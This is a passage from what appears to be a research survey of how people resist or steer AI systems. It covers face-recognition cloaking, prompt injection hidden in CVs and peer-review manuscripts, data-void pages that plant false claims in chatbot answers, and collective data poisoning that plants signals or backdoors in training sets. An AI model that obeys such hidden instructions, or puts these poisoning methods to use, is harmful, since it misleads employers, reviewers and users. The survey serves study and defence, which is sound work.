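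*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct reply to the ageing argument. It accepts that cloaks offer no guarantee, but argues that it is unreasonable to demand one when individuals face governments and large companies. A cloak can still give cover, delay recognition, let people deny that they were hiding and serve as a protest. The paper's example is a man with a professional profile who also posts about politics under another name. If software doesn't match his political pictures to his profile, somebody has to examine them individually, which is expensive to do for millions of people.

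That is a fair defence of cloaking for a protester who needs a few months of anonymity. It is much weaker for someone hiding from a violent former partner, because the partner may search again next year with better software.

Lagogiannis and colleagues also built 80 protective filters that imitate Instagram's. The strongest was a black-and-white filter called Moon. Three open recognisers, including one not used to train the filter, matched only 1% to 10% of Moon-filtered pictures with their originals, compared with 47% to 97% of pictures protected by LowKey. However, much of the protection disappears if the searcher applies the same filter to their own picture of the person. Choosing among many filters makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a searcher who can wait for a recogniser that works despite all of them.

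Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, PerceptFace, which replaces the face with a slightly different person's and keeps the hair, pose and background. It protected at least 99% of pictures against both commercial services. It should stay effective for longer than added noise, because it removes details of the face instead of exploiting a recogniser's mistakes. Participants shown nine photographs still picked out the altered picture of a celebrity 91% of the time. But a future system that looks at hair, build and clothing might recognise the person from the same cues that friends use, and the tests did not include such a system.

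### Hiding from the camera

By the time of a query, the operator has already installed a recogniser, so the person acts second and can adapt to it. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed colourful patterns on spectacle frames, and a system classified one man wearing a pair as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. That system could identify only ten people, so it had far fewer possible answers than a search of millions.

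The designer of such a pattern, *P*, looks for colours that keep the wearer's embedding far from their stored one under many conditions:

minimise over *P* the average, across conditions *t*, of cos(*f*(*t*(*x*, *P*)), *f*(*g*))

Here *x* is the wearer's face, *g* is the stored photograph and *t* is a random combination of angle, lighting and distance. Designers also penalise abrupt colour changes, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes how some designers model the way a sticker bends on skin. It also reports that flat accessories work less well on commercial systems and that checks for fake faces can detect them. Three-dimensional designs have got past several commercial checks and two access-control systems.

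Make-up has been less effective. In figures that Yahn and colleagues collected, an early make-up method protected 14% of pictures on average and a patterned hat sticker protected 10%, even in digital tests without real lighting or movement.

Recent work tries to make physical patterns easier to use. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) looks for one face pattern that works for everybody, and tests three patterns on 20 people in 1,120 photographs. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) displays a pattern on a phone screen, which avoids problems with printed colours. It reports better results against commercial services and a real camera than earlier attacks, but the user has to upload a clean photograph to a server to get a personal pattern.

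Moving second is less of an advantage than it seems. Someone walking past a camera usually doesn't know which recogniser it uses, and never learns whether the pattern worked. If the operator keeps the recording, it can search the footage again in five years with a newer recogniser. The patterned glasses may then fail against the newer recogniser, as a cloaked photograph can.

### What people are willing to post

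A cloak also has to look good enough to use. People downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, but few cloak their photographs regularly. In *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked 15 people to try Fawkes and LowKey on their own pictures. Participants doubted that the tool was working when they couldn't see a change, and many disliked how they looked when they could, describing an "uncanny valley" effect.

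The team turned these reactions into 106 candidate statements and cut them to eight, which cover how a picture looks, how the change affects the person's identity and whether the person would share it. The team refined the scale with 215 people and validated it with 30. These 245 people helped build the scale, so the finding that people disliked the tools comes from the 15 interviews.

Lagogiannis and colleagues then used the scale with 630 people. Moon scored significantly higher than Fawkes and LowKey in both rounds, although it changes a picture far more. People evidently mind an obvious filter less than a faint blemish. But participants rated photographs of strangers, and they saw a weaker version of Moon that doesn't alter the face's structure. That version defeated the recogniser it was trained on, but another recogniser still matched 99.6% of the altered pictures. The stronger version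 can distort noses and add ghostly features, and nobody has asked people whether they would post pictures altered this way.

### Covering up, taking pictures down and banning databases

Covering the face is cruder than wearing a pattern, but it relies less on a recogniser's weaknesses because later software cannot recover details the camera never recorded. A surgical mask alone leaves enough of the face visible for the best algorithms to recognise most people. In 2020 NIST found that masks raised those algorithms' failure rate from about 0.3% to about 5%, and developers have since trained their systems on masked faces. Sunglasses, a hat and a mask together hide more, but they attract attention and some places restrict them.

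Taking photographs down can also help. Getting her friend to remove the one uncloaked picture before anyone collects it would protect Alice more than cloaking another hundred. If a gallery already holds the picture, she has to ask the gallery's operator to delete it. Neither removal nor cloaking affects passport photographs and mugshots, which the authorities take themselves.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation instead of better cloaks. A ban can cover old photographs as well as new ones, and it protects people who have never heard of Fawkes. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage, though it does not ban police galleries built from other sources. Enforcement is harder when the company is abroad. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million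 in 2024 under earlier privacy law, and Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

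## Writing text that models read when they are used

People can change their words much more easily than their faces. They can revise a job application, post, research paper or website before a model processes it. The changes can affect the model's output immediately, but the effect may disappear when the operator switches to another model.

### Adjusting to a threshold

Most changes people make to suit a model are honest. An applicant who has spent five years fixing office computers may call the job "IT support" because the advert uses that term. Others take a course they don't need, or exaggerate. Researchers study these changes as strategic classification, in which people alter the information a classifier receives and its operator tries to anticipate what they will alter.

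*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) sets out the usual model. A person has features *x*, and an institution accepts anyone whose score reaches a threshold. Changing *x* to *x′* costs *c*(*x*, *x′*), and changing nothing costs nothing. If acceptance is worth *b*, the person chooses the *x′* that maximises

*b* × *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *f*(*x′*) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal.

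Suppose acceptance is worth 2, each extra point costs 0.1 and the threshold is 60. Reaching 60 costs someone with 45 points 1.5, which leaves them 0.5 better off. It would cost someone with 35 points 2.5, which is more than acceptance is worth, so they don't try. Anyone who starts with more than 40 points but fewer than 60 will raise their score, so a threshold meant to admit people with 60 points admits people who started with just over 40.

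The operator can respond by raising the threshold to 80. Only people who started with more than 60 now find it worth paying, so the operator accepts roughly the people it wanted. But someone who started with 65 was already qualified and must now pay 1.5 to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to qualified people the social burden. If qualified applicants are spread evenly between 60 and 100 points, half of them have to pay, and the social burden is 0.5, a quarter of what acceptance is worth.

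Unequal costs make this worse. If each point costs 0.2 for a qualified applicant who can't afford coaching, going from 65 to 80 would cost 3, which is more than acceptance is worth, so the applicant drops out.

A different problem arises when people can gain points with very little effort, for example by adding a sentence to a CV in a few seconds instead of spending months on a course. If the effort per point is 0.01, anyone within 200 points of the threshold will adjust, which on a 100-point scale means everybody.

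### Instructions and data in one channel

A screening program typically gives a language model an instruction, such as "rank these applicants", followed by the text of their CVs. The model reads both as one sequence of tokens, so text in a CV can act as an instruction. Prompt injection means putting text into the data to make the model do something other than the operator's task.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, distinguish instruction injection, which gives the model an order, from data injection, which only adds content that might help the applicant, such as a list of skills. In the cases they studied, applicants hid the text from human readers, for example by matching its colour to the page, but software could still extract it.

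### Hidden text in CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of adding one sentence to a CV. They asked two models to rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job. The added sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to prefer them.

When all ten candidates had the same experience, praise in one CV raised it by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. The largest possible average gain is about 4.5 places, because a candidate competing with nine equals starts in the middle on average. An instruction to the model raised a CV by 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

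The advantage shrank as more applicants added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had almost disappeared once eight in ten had done so, because they were all competing for the same top places.

The researchers also tested a mixed group, in which half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places. Baxi and colleagues say weaker candidates occasionally overtook stronger ones, but this must have been common with this model and instruction, since even a CV that always started last would finish between third and fourth on average. The CVs were otherwise nearly identical and the experiment only measured rankings, so the effect on actual hiring may be smaller.

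Few real applicants seem to hide text. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for hidden text. More than 90% of these contained extra data but no instructions. Some dated from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. In the dataset covering the longest period, the share rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

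The 1% figure is better treated as a rough estimate, because the detector could err in both directions. The researchers call it a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but their manual check also suggests that about 14% of the flagged CVs were flagged by mistake, often because of decorative text or fragments of a watermark.

hireEZ has added the researchers' two detectors to its own product. An applicant who really has the skills therefore has little reason to hide them in white text. Listing them openly gives the model the same information without making the applicant look like a cheat.

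### Instructions to reviewers

Some researchers have also hidden instructions in their manuscripts in case reviewers use a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend accepting the paper, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of strengths for the model to praise.

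When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of these instructions, they had little effect. The model mentioned weaknesses even though the hidden text forbade it, and it rated the paper highly with or without the instructions. More carefully written text can have a larger effect. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes experiments in which hidden instructions reliably changed a review's tone or stopped the model from producing a useful one. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), which used 1,000 papers from a machine learning conference, also found a high risk of manipulation.

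After Nikkei Asia reported the practice in July 2025, a co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, promised to withdraw one of the papers. A professor at Waseda University defended the hidden text as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, said that trying to win a favourable review this way was scientific misconduct.

Most venues also forbid reviewers from pasting in a chatbot's review. The human–computer interaction conference CHI cautions reviewers against using language models at all, according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025).

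Conference organisers can also hide instructions for models to include an unusual phrase in their reviews. A review containing that phrase probably came from a model. ICML did this in 2026 to reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected hundreds of papers by reviewers it caught.

### Text that resists profiling

Language models can infer where someone lives or roughly how old they are from remarks in ordinary posts. They do this much faster than a person could, which makes it practical to profile many people. Removing obvious identifiers gives only limited protection, because the models also use indirect clues.

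In *Data Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Agnew, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used prompt injection to protect text from models that extract personal details. Their tool inserts a short passage that diverts the model to a different, harmless task. One model writes a candidate passage, a second tries to extract personal details from the protected text, and a third rates how far the result is from the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tool tries new passages until one scores at least 7, which takes fewer than 20 attempts.

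The main tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Without the protection, GPT-4o identified the gender, birth date or location of people in invented Reddit profiles only 40% of the time, and Llama 10%. With it, both almost always failed, though the low starting rates make this result less impressive. News articles were a harder test of the protection, because GPT-4o could answer 80% of questions about them without it. With the protection, GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 20% in many of the tests, and Llama's fell from 35% to zero.

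The researchers also tried 11 countermeasures that a snooper might use, such as paraphrasing the text first or running a detector on it. None restored GPT-4o's accuracy on the news articles to above 50%. On the Reddit profiles, a detector called Prompt Guard defeated the protection about a quarter of the time, but it also deleted ordinary sentences by mistake, which made the model fail more often.

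A passage that worked on one text also protected other texts about 75% of the time against the same model. Passages created with Llama protected texts against GPT-4o about 50% of the time. A member of the public could expect a rate closer to 50%, since they don't know which model a stranger will use.

All of these models date from 2024, as do the versions of Claude and Gemini in a smaller test, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The CV experiment is some evidence that the underlying weakness persisted after 2024, because one sentence had more influence on DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, than on GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. This doesn't mean that a passage from 2024 would still protect anyone from the leading models of 2026.

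Protected text, like a cloaked photograph, becomes less secure as newer models appear. The protection may also interfere with tools that the writer's readers use, such as a chatbot that translates or summarises posts. Leaving a detail out is safer than trying to protect it, whichever models come later.

### Pages written for retrieval

A new web page can change a chatbot's answer within a day. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a contest he had made up. Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

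Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page that ranked her first, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support by then, because several blog posts had repeated it, as had his own BBC article, which said the claim was false.

Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had no competition. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable coverage a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested 56 data voids. They wrote one page about each, with harmless false claims, such as that small aircraft at an air show are always red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims.

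The pages appeared in 31% of answers, usually as a cited source. Sceptical questions reduced that share only slightly, and the choice of chatbot made no large difference.

Where the researchers put a page mattered much more. They published 20 pages on an established website and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google, and these 41 pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. The other 15 were on new sites that they left for search engines to find. Since 41/56 × 42.3% is already 31%, those 15 pages must have contributed almost nothing.

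The experiment covers a narrow situation, because Guerra and colleagues chose subjects that ChatGPT could find little about, and the questions used the key terms from the planted pages. A planted page on a widely covered subject, such as the best laptop, would compete with thousands of others.

An honest writer can also fill a data void. For example, the rural clinic whose opening hours a chatbot had never learned could post them clearly on its own website. Guerra and colleagues also examined which kinds of pages ChatGPT retrieved in a standard web search test. Pages that used accurate technical terms had 2.3 times the odds of being retrieved, and pages with statistics had 2.1 times the odds. Pages stuffed with keywords had much lower odds. These are correlations, and better-known sites may be more likely to use precise terms and figures.

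### How the Pravda network reaches chatbots

Text from the Pravda network's pro-Kremlin websites can reach a chatbot through training or through a search it runs while answering, and researchers disagree about which matters more. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to training in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes describes an attempt to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages they fetch.

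Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that gaps in search results explain most of what NewsGuard found. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. Almost all these citations came from questions about obscure details that appeared in Pravda stories but not in reputable outlets. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

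That pattern could also come from training, because a model that had learned Pravda's claims that way would be most likely to repeat them on obscure subjects, where little else in its data contradicts them. The citations are better evidence for search, because a chatbot that links to an article has usually just fetched it. The data-void experiment also shows that search alone can produce this effect, since the researchers had only just published their pages.

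DFRLab argues that the network influences models through training. It found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. But the training data of the model it tested ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't check whether any model had learned from them. The text it got the model to reproduce came from other sources, including the Russian state broadcaster RT. DFRLab recovered nothing from another Russian propaganda site that had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, so a site's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that its text reaches a model.

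Gaps in search results therefore explain the known Pravda citations better than training does. Training could still matter for newer models, as it did with Chinese state media.

The two explanations call for different responses. An operator can block a website from its search results immediately, and a newspaper can fill a gap with one good article. Claims a model has already learned are much harder to remove, so the operator has to filter the data before training.

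How often people see such claims depends heavily on what they ask. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five leading models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. When the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Demos, a British think tank, got a higher figure when it asked about claims from one outlet under EU sanctions, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the outlet's claims, while 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Ridl describes, found that questions about NATO or peace talks produced links to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees did.

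NewsGuard and Demos tested chatbots on claims that someone was actively spreading. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but results for ordinary questions are a better guide to what most users see.

### Screening what a model reads

Operators can train a model to ignore instructions inside data, restrict what it can do, or scan the data before the model reads it. Scanning works badly on CVs. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text.

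| Detector | Share of the 100 CVs with hidden text that it found | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel found the most hidden text, but only by flagging nearly every CV. The other two detectors mostly look for commands, but a hidden list of skills contains none and, as plain text, looks the same as an honest list.

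The researchers' own detectors instead look for text that software can extract but a person can't see. The quicker one checks properties such as colour and font size, then passes anything suspicious to a language model. It takes 1.35 seconds and costs about $0.0001 per CV. The slower one compares an image of each page with the extracted text, which takes about 25 seconds and costs $0.0134. Its warnings are correct more often (92.7% against 86.1%), but it flags fewer CVs.

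Neither method would help against Germain's page, where everything was visible. For web pages, the operator has to judge whether the source is reliable. In May 2026 Google updated its spam policy to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers in its search engine (Corbeels, 2026, *Google AI Spam Policy*). *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research from Cornell Tech on why such manipulation is difficult to stop at the source.

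Companies commonly publish lists of the best products and put their own first, but there are signs of progress against this tactic. The search consultant Lily Ray found that Google's AI Overviews had cut citations of such lists by 38% (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Of the AI answers that did use one of these lists, 83% didn't mention the company that wrote it, so the list may mostly have promoted the company's rivals.

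An operator could also require a second, independent source before a chatbot repeats a claim. This rule would have blocked most of the pages in the data-void experiment, but it would also block the clinic's opening hours, which probably appear only on the clinic's own site. The chatbot could instead give the answer with a warning that it depends on a single page. In the experiment, the chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content that they cited or used.

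## How many people it takes to change a model together

An applicant who adds a sentence to a CV changes how a model ranks that one CV. If the platform later trains the model on the CVs it receives, applicants who all make the same change can alter the model itself. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. How many people it takes depends mainly on their goal. In one experiment, fewer than a hundred altered CVs taught a model a new association, but weakening a model by withholding data may take a third of its users.

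### Planting a signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the basic theory. A fraction α of the people who supply training data form a collective. Every member makes the same small change to their record, called the signal, and attaches the same label. For example, freelancers might add an unusual symbol to their CVs and list themselves as database administrators. The firm trains on everybody's records together. Success, S(α), is the share of ordinary records that the trained model would give the chosen label if somebody added the signal to them. Hardt and colleagues proved that

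S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

- ξ is the largest share of ordinary records that already contain the signal.
- Δ measures how strongly those records favour a different label. It is the largest gap between the probability of their most likely label and the probability of the collective's label, so it is never more than 1.
- ε measures how far the trained model is from the best possible model for the data, with zero meaning a perfect one.

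Suppose the collective supplies 1% of the records, Δ is 1 and ε is 0. If the signal appears in 0.05% of other people's records, the collective is guaranteed to succeed on about 95% of records, because 99 × 0.0005 is about 0.05. If it appears in 1% of them, the guarantee falls to 1%. The formula gives only a minimum, so the collective may do better in practice.

Rarity matters so much because other people's records with the signal can cancel out the collective's. In a dataset of a million records, the collective has 10,000 with the signal. If the signal appears in 0.05% of everyone else's records, they have about 495. A perfect model goes with the majority for each kind of record, so those 495 can cancel out at most 495 of the collective's, or about 5%. If the rate is 1%, everyone else has 9,900, which is almost enough to cancel out all of the collective's records.

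The formula overstates the influence of very small groups when the model is imperfect. It measures ε across all the data, so a model with an ε of 1% could be unaffected by a collective that supplies 0.1% of the records and still count as nearly perfect. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter version, in which the collective's share of the data has to outweigh the model's error before the group gets any guarantee.

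### Tests on CVs and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 CVs from a freelancing platform, 25,000 of them used for training. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each CV with up to ten IT skills. The collective inserted a rare formatting symbol throughout its CVs and changed their labels to a chosen skill. It needed fewer than 100 altered CVs for near-perfect success. The spacing of the symbol made little difference as long as no other CV contained it. Longer training made the model easier to influence, as the theory predicts, because a better-trained model learns rare patterns more completely.

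Many people can't choose their own label, because an employer or the platform assigns it. In that case, only people who already have the desired label add the signal. The guarantee becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *p*)/(*p*α)) × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

where *p* is the lowest probability of the desired label for any kind of record. With the same 1% collective and a signal found in 0.05% of other records, the guarantee is 95% if *p* is 0.5 but only 55% if *p* is 0.1. In the experiment, this strategy needed about 10% of the people who had the chosen skill. That was roughly 250 CVs for database administrators, the rarest of the three skills tested, and 1,250 for software developers, the most common. It reliably added the skill to the model's list of tags, but it often failed to make that skill the model's first choice.

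Music fans have an easier task because they can edit their playlists whenever they like. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who promote a little-known artist by adding one song to playlists they control. Where they place the song matters. One strategy is to put it right after one of the many songs that appear in very few playlists, because the model has seen few examples of what should follow them. The researchers tested the idea on a recommender model that a major streaming platform had made public.

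*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, and the losses were not concentrated on any single artist. Forty times a very small number may still be small, so the effect would help an unknown band more than one that wants a hit. The result also comes from a published model, and a live service may have extra rules against manipulation.

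### Making a model ignore something

A collective may want to remove an association that the model has already learned. Video makers, for example, might want a recommender to ignore a video's length. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Members give each record the label it would most likely have if nobody knew the length, and the guarantee is

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) × τ − ε/(1 − ε)

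Success here is the share of records for which the model gives the same answer with and without the length. Hiding the length changes the probability of each label, and τ is the largest of these changes, averaged over the records. If τ is 5% and the model is perfect, guaranteeing 90% success requires half of all contributors to take part. Planting a rare signal is much easier because hardly anything in the data contradicts it, whereas erasing a signal means outweighing everybody else's records.

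Erasing also requires members to know how labels depend on length across the whole population. No member can see this alone, but a collective can estimate it by pooling members' records. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) develops this idea so a collective can calculate its guarantee before acting.

Members can also work together to check whether a symbol is rare before planting it. If 6,000 members check their original CVs and none contains the symbol, they can be about 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 0.05% of all CVs. This assumes that members' CVs resemble everyone else's, which may be wrong if the collective recruits from one profession.

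### Mistakes and rival groups

The original theory assumes that every member follows the instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with members who used the wrong symbol or put the right one in the wrong places. In some cases, enough mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%.

A collective with 0.25% of the CVs and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% of the CVs and a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly, about 75 per 25,000 CVs compared with 56, so its careless members seem to have harmed the effort. In Karan and colleagues' theory, this happens when some members use the right signal with the wrong label, because their records then count against the collective. An organiser with limited time may gain more from checking existing members' work than from recruiting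 new members.

Separate collectives can get in each other's way even if they all follow their own instructions. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, add a penalty for this. For a perfect model, it is

ξ′ × (total share of rival collectives)/(share of this collective)

where ξ′ is the largest share of any other collective's records that contain this collective's signal. Only collectives that want a different label count as rivals. Take the 1% collective with the 95% guarantee, and add another of the same size that uses the same signal in a tenth of its records. If the second group wants a different label, the first group's guarantee drops to about 85%. If the rival is three times as large, the guarantee drops to about 65%. Two groups that want the same label impose no penalty on each other.

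The paper's example is a city that uses a model to choose measures against extreme heat and flooding for each neighbourhood. Residents' associations could each document local problems in a consistent way to make the model recommend measures such as more trees or rain gardens. It would help if they first agreed on terms, so that "flooding" means the same thing in every neighbourhood's reports. The 2026 version by Battiloro and colleagues lets each group calculate a guarantee with only partial knowledge of the others. Its bounds held for models trained on edited US Census data, but no residents took part.

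### How the operator's training changes the number

Some training methods give a small collective more influence than its size suggests. An operator that wants its model to work well for minorities may train it once, find the examples it got wrong and give them more weight in a second round. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, showed that the collective's effective share then becomes

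α × (λ*e*_c + 1 − *e*_c)/(λ*e* + 1 − *e*)

where λ is the extra weight, *e* is the first model's error rate on all the data and *e*_c is its error rate on the collective's records. Suppose a collective supplies 1% of the data and λ is 5. If the first model gets 90% of the collective's records wrong but only 10% of all records, the collective counts as 3.3% of the data. In a test on photographs, this advantage reversed once the collective passed about 10% of the data, because the first model had already learned the signal and got fewer of its records wrong.

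With another method for protecting minorities, the collective's influence on the model is strong at one point in training and almost absent a little later. In one experiment, a collective that supplied 30% of the training data had no success when the operator kept the version of the model that scored best on test data containing none of the collective's records. Operators who use such methods can therefore defend themselves by keeping some test data that outsiders can't alter.

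#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. If two datasets differ in one record, the probability that training produces a model in any given set can differ between them by a factor of at most eᵇ, plus a tiny allowance. The number *b* is the privacy budget, which researchers usually write as ε, though it is unrelated to the ε above. With a budget of 1, one person can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7. The limit loosens quickly for groups, and ten people acting together could multiply the probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

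Training with differential privacy usually has two steps. The operator first calculates how each example would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed size. The operator then adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The first step probably affects a collective more than it affects most contributors, because an example that pairs a strange symbol with an unexpected label tends to produce a large change.

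Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on CVs, handwritten digits, photographs and bank customers' records, with privacy budgets from 1 to 15. On all four datasets, stronger privacy meant a collective needed more members for near-perfect success. They also proved a guarantee in which a larger collective pulls the model towards its target faster, while the noise added for privacy pushes the model away at random.

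The noise also makes the model less accurate, so an operator can't use it to block a large collective without harming its own product. Solanki and colleagues point out that privacy could still give companies an excuse to resist collective action, but they found no specific evidence that any company had used it that way. Collectives also have a reason to want some privacy. A larger privacy budget gives them more influence but makes it easier for someone to work out from the model who took part.

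### Why withholding takes so many people

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data to make a model worse. Each extra record improves a model less than the one before, so an operator with plenty of data can lose a lot of it before users notice. Suppose a model's error is proportional to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of records. Losing 1% of the records raises the error by 0.1%, and losing half raises it by only 7%.

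These effects depend on the share of useful data that the strikers take away. Ten thousand strikers are 1% of a million users but 0.001% of a billion. But a collective that plants a signal no one else uses has no competing records, however large the dataset is. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models had no competing records either.

A fixed number of people is enough only while few other records contain the signal, though. If 0.05% of other records contain it, 10,000 people have a 95% guarantee in a dataset of one million. They have no guarantee in a dataset of 100 million, because about 50,000 other records contain the signal.

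Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, compared data strikes with conscious data contribution, which means giving data to a competitor. Contributors don't have to leave the company they object to, since two companies can use copies of the same data. Earlier simulations had suggested that a data strike against a recommender could have a real impact if about 30% to 50% of its users took part. A small competitor is short of data, so each contribution helps it much more than the same loss hurts a large company.

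Vincent and Hecht simulated this with recommenders for films and Pinterest posts, and with classifiers for images and text. When 20% of users gave their data to the small company, it got at least 80% of the way to the best performance possible with everyone's data. In some cases, 5% of users got it halfway. With a strike alone, 80% of users would have to delete their data to bring the large company down to the level the small one reached with 20% of the data. The simulations used models of modest size, and a new company now needs far more than its users' records to build a leading chatbot.

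### QuitGPT and the value of scarce data

The QuitGPT campaign asks people to stop using ChatGPT. It grew quickly after OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to supply its models for classified US military networks. By 2 March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, including those who had cancelled a subscription, signed up on the campaign's website or just shared a boycott message (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a later claim of more than 2.5 million, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

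Even if all 2.5 million had been weekly users and had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of its users. That is about a hundredth of the share that had an impact in the early simulations. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found the campaign still active in June, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public. That month, the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT's app had reached a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). It is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to tell whether the campaign slowed that growth.

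QuitGPT is more of a consumer boycott than a data strike. When a subscriber who had already opted out of training cancels, OpenAI loses money but no training data. The campaign suggested rivals such as Claude and Gemini, as well as services that promise more privacy. A subscriber who switches to Claude and allows training on their chats is making a conscious data contribution, but switching to a service that keeps no chats doesn't help train any model.

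In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (March 2026), Vincent used the campaign to reconsider the whole approach. Larger training sets have made each person's data matter less, so it is now harder to weaken a model's general abilities by withholding data. But companies now sell AI for many specialised jobs, and the AI for each job may depend on a few experts who can supply good examples or judge its answers. Vincent thinks data for evaluating models is especially powerful, because a company that can't measure how well a model does a task will struggle to improve it or convince customers that it works.

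If only ten specialists know a rare disease well and seven of them refuse to evaluate a medical model, the company developing it loses most of the available expertise, even though those seven are a negligible share of its users. Those who refuse must still be a large share of the specialists, but that takes only a few people. The company can respond by licensing data, generating it with other models or paying the other three specialists more. Vincent expects such responses to shift bargaining power towards people who can provide whatever data remains scarce. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it lacks a test as direct as the CV experiment.

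Moving between chatbots has become easier, since most of what a user would want to take is text. Vincent recommends opting out of training by default, exporting valuable chats and changing services now and then, so that users can easily join a later campaign.

### Getting people to join

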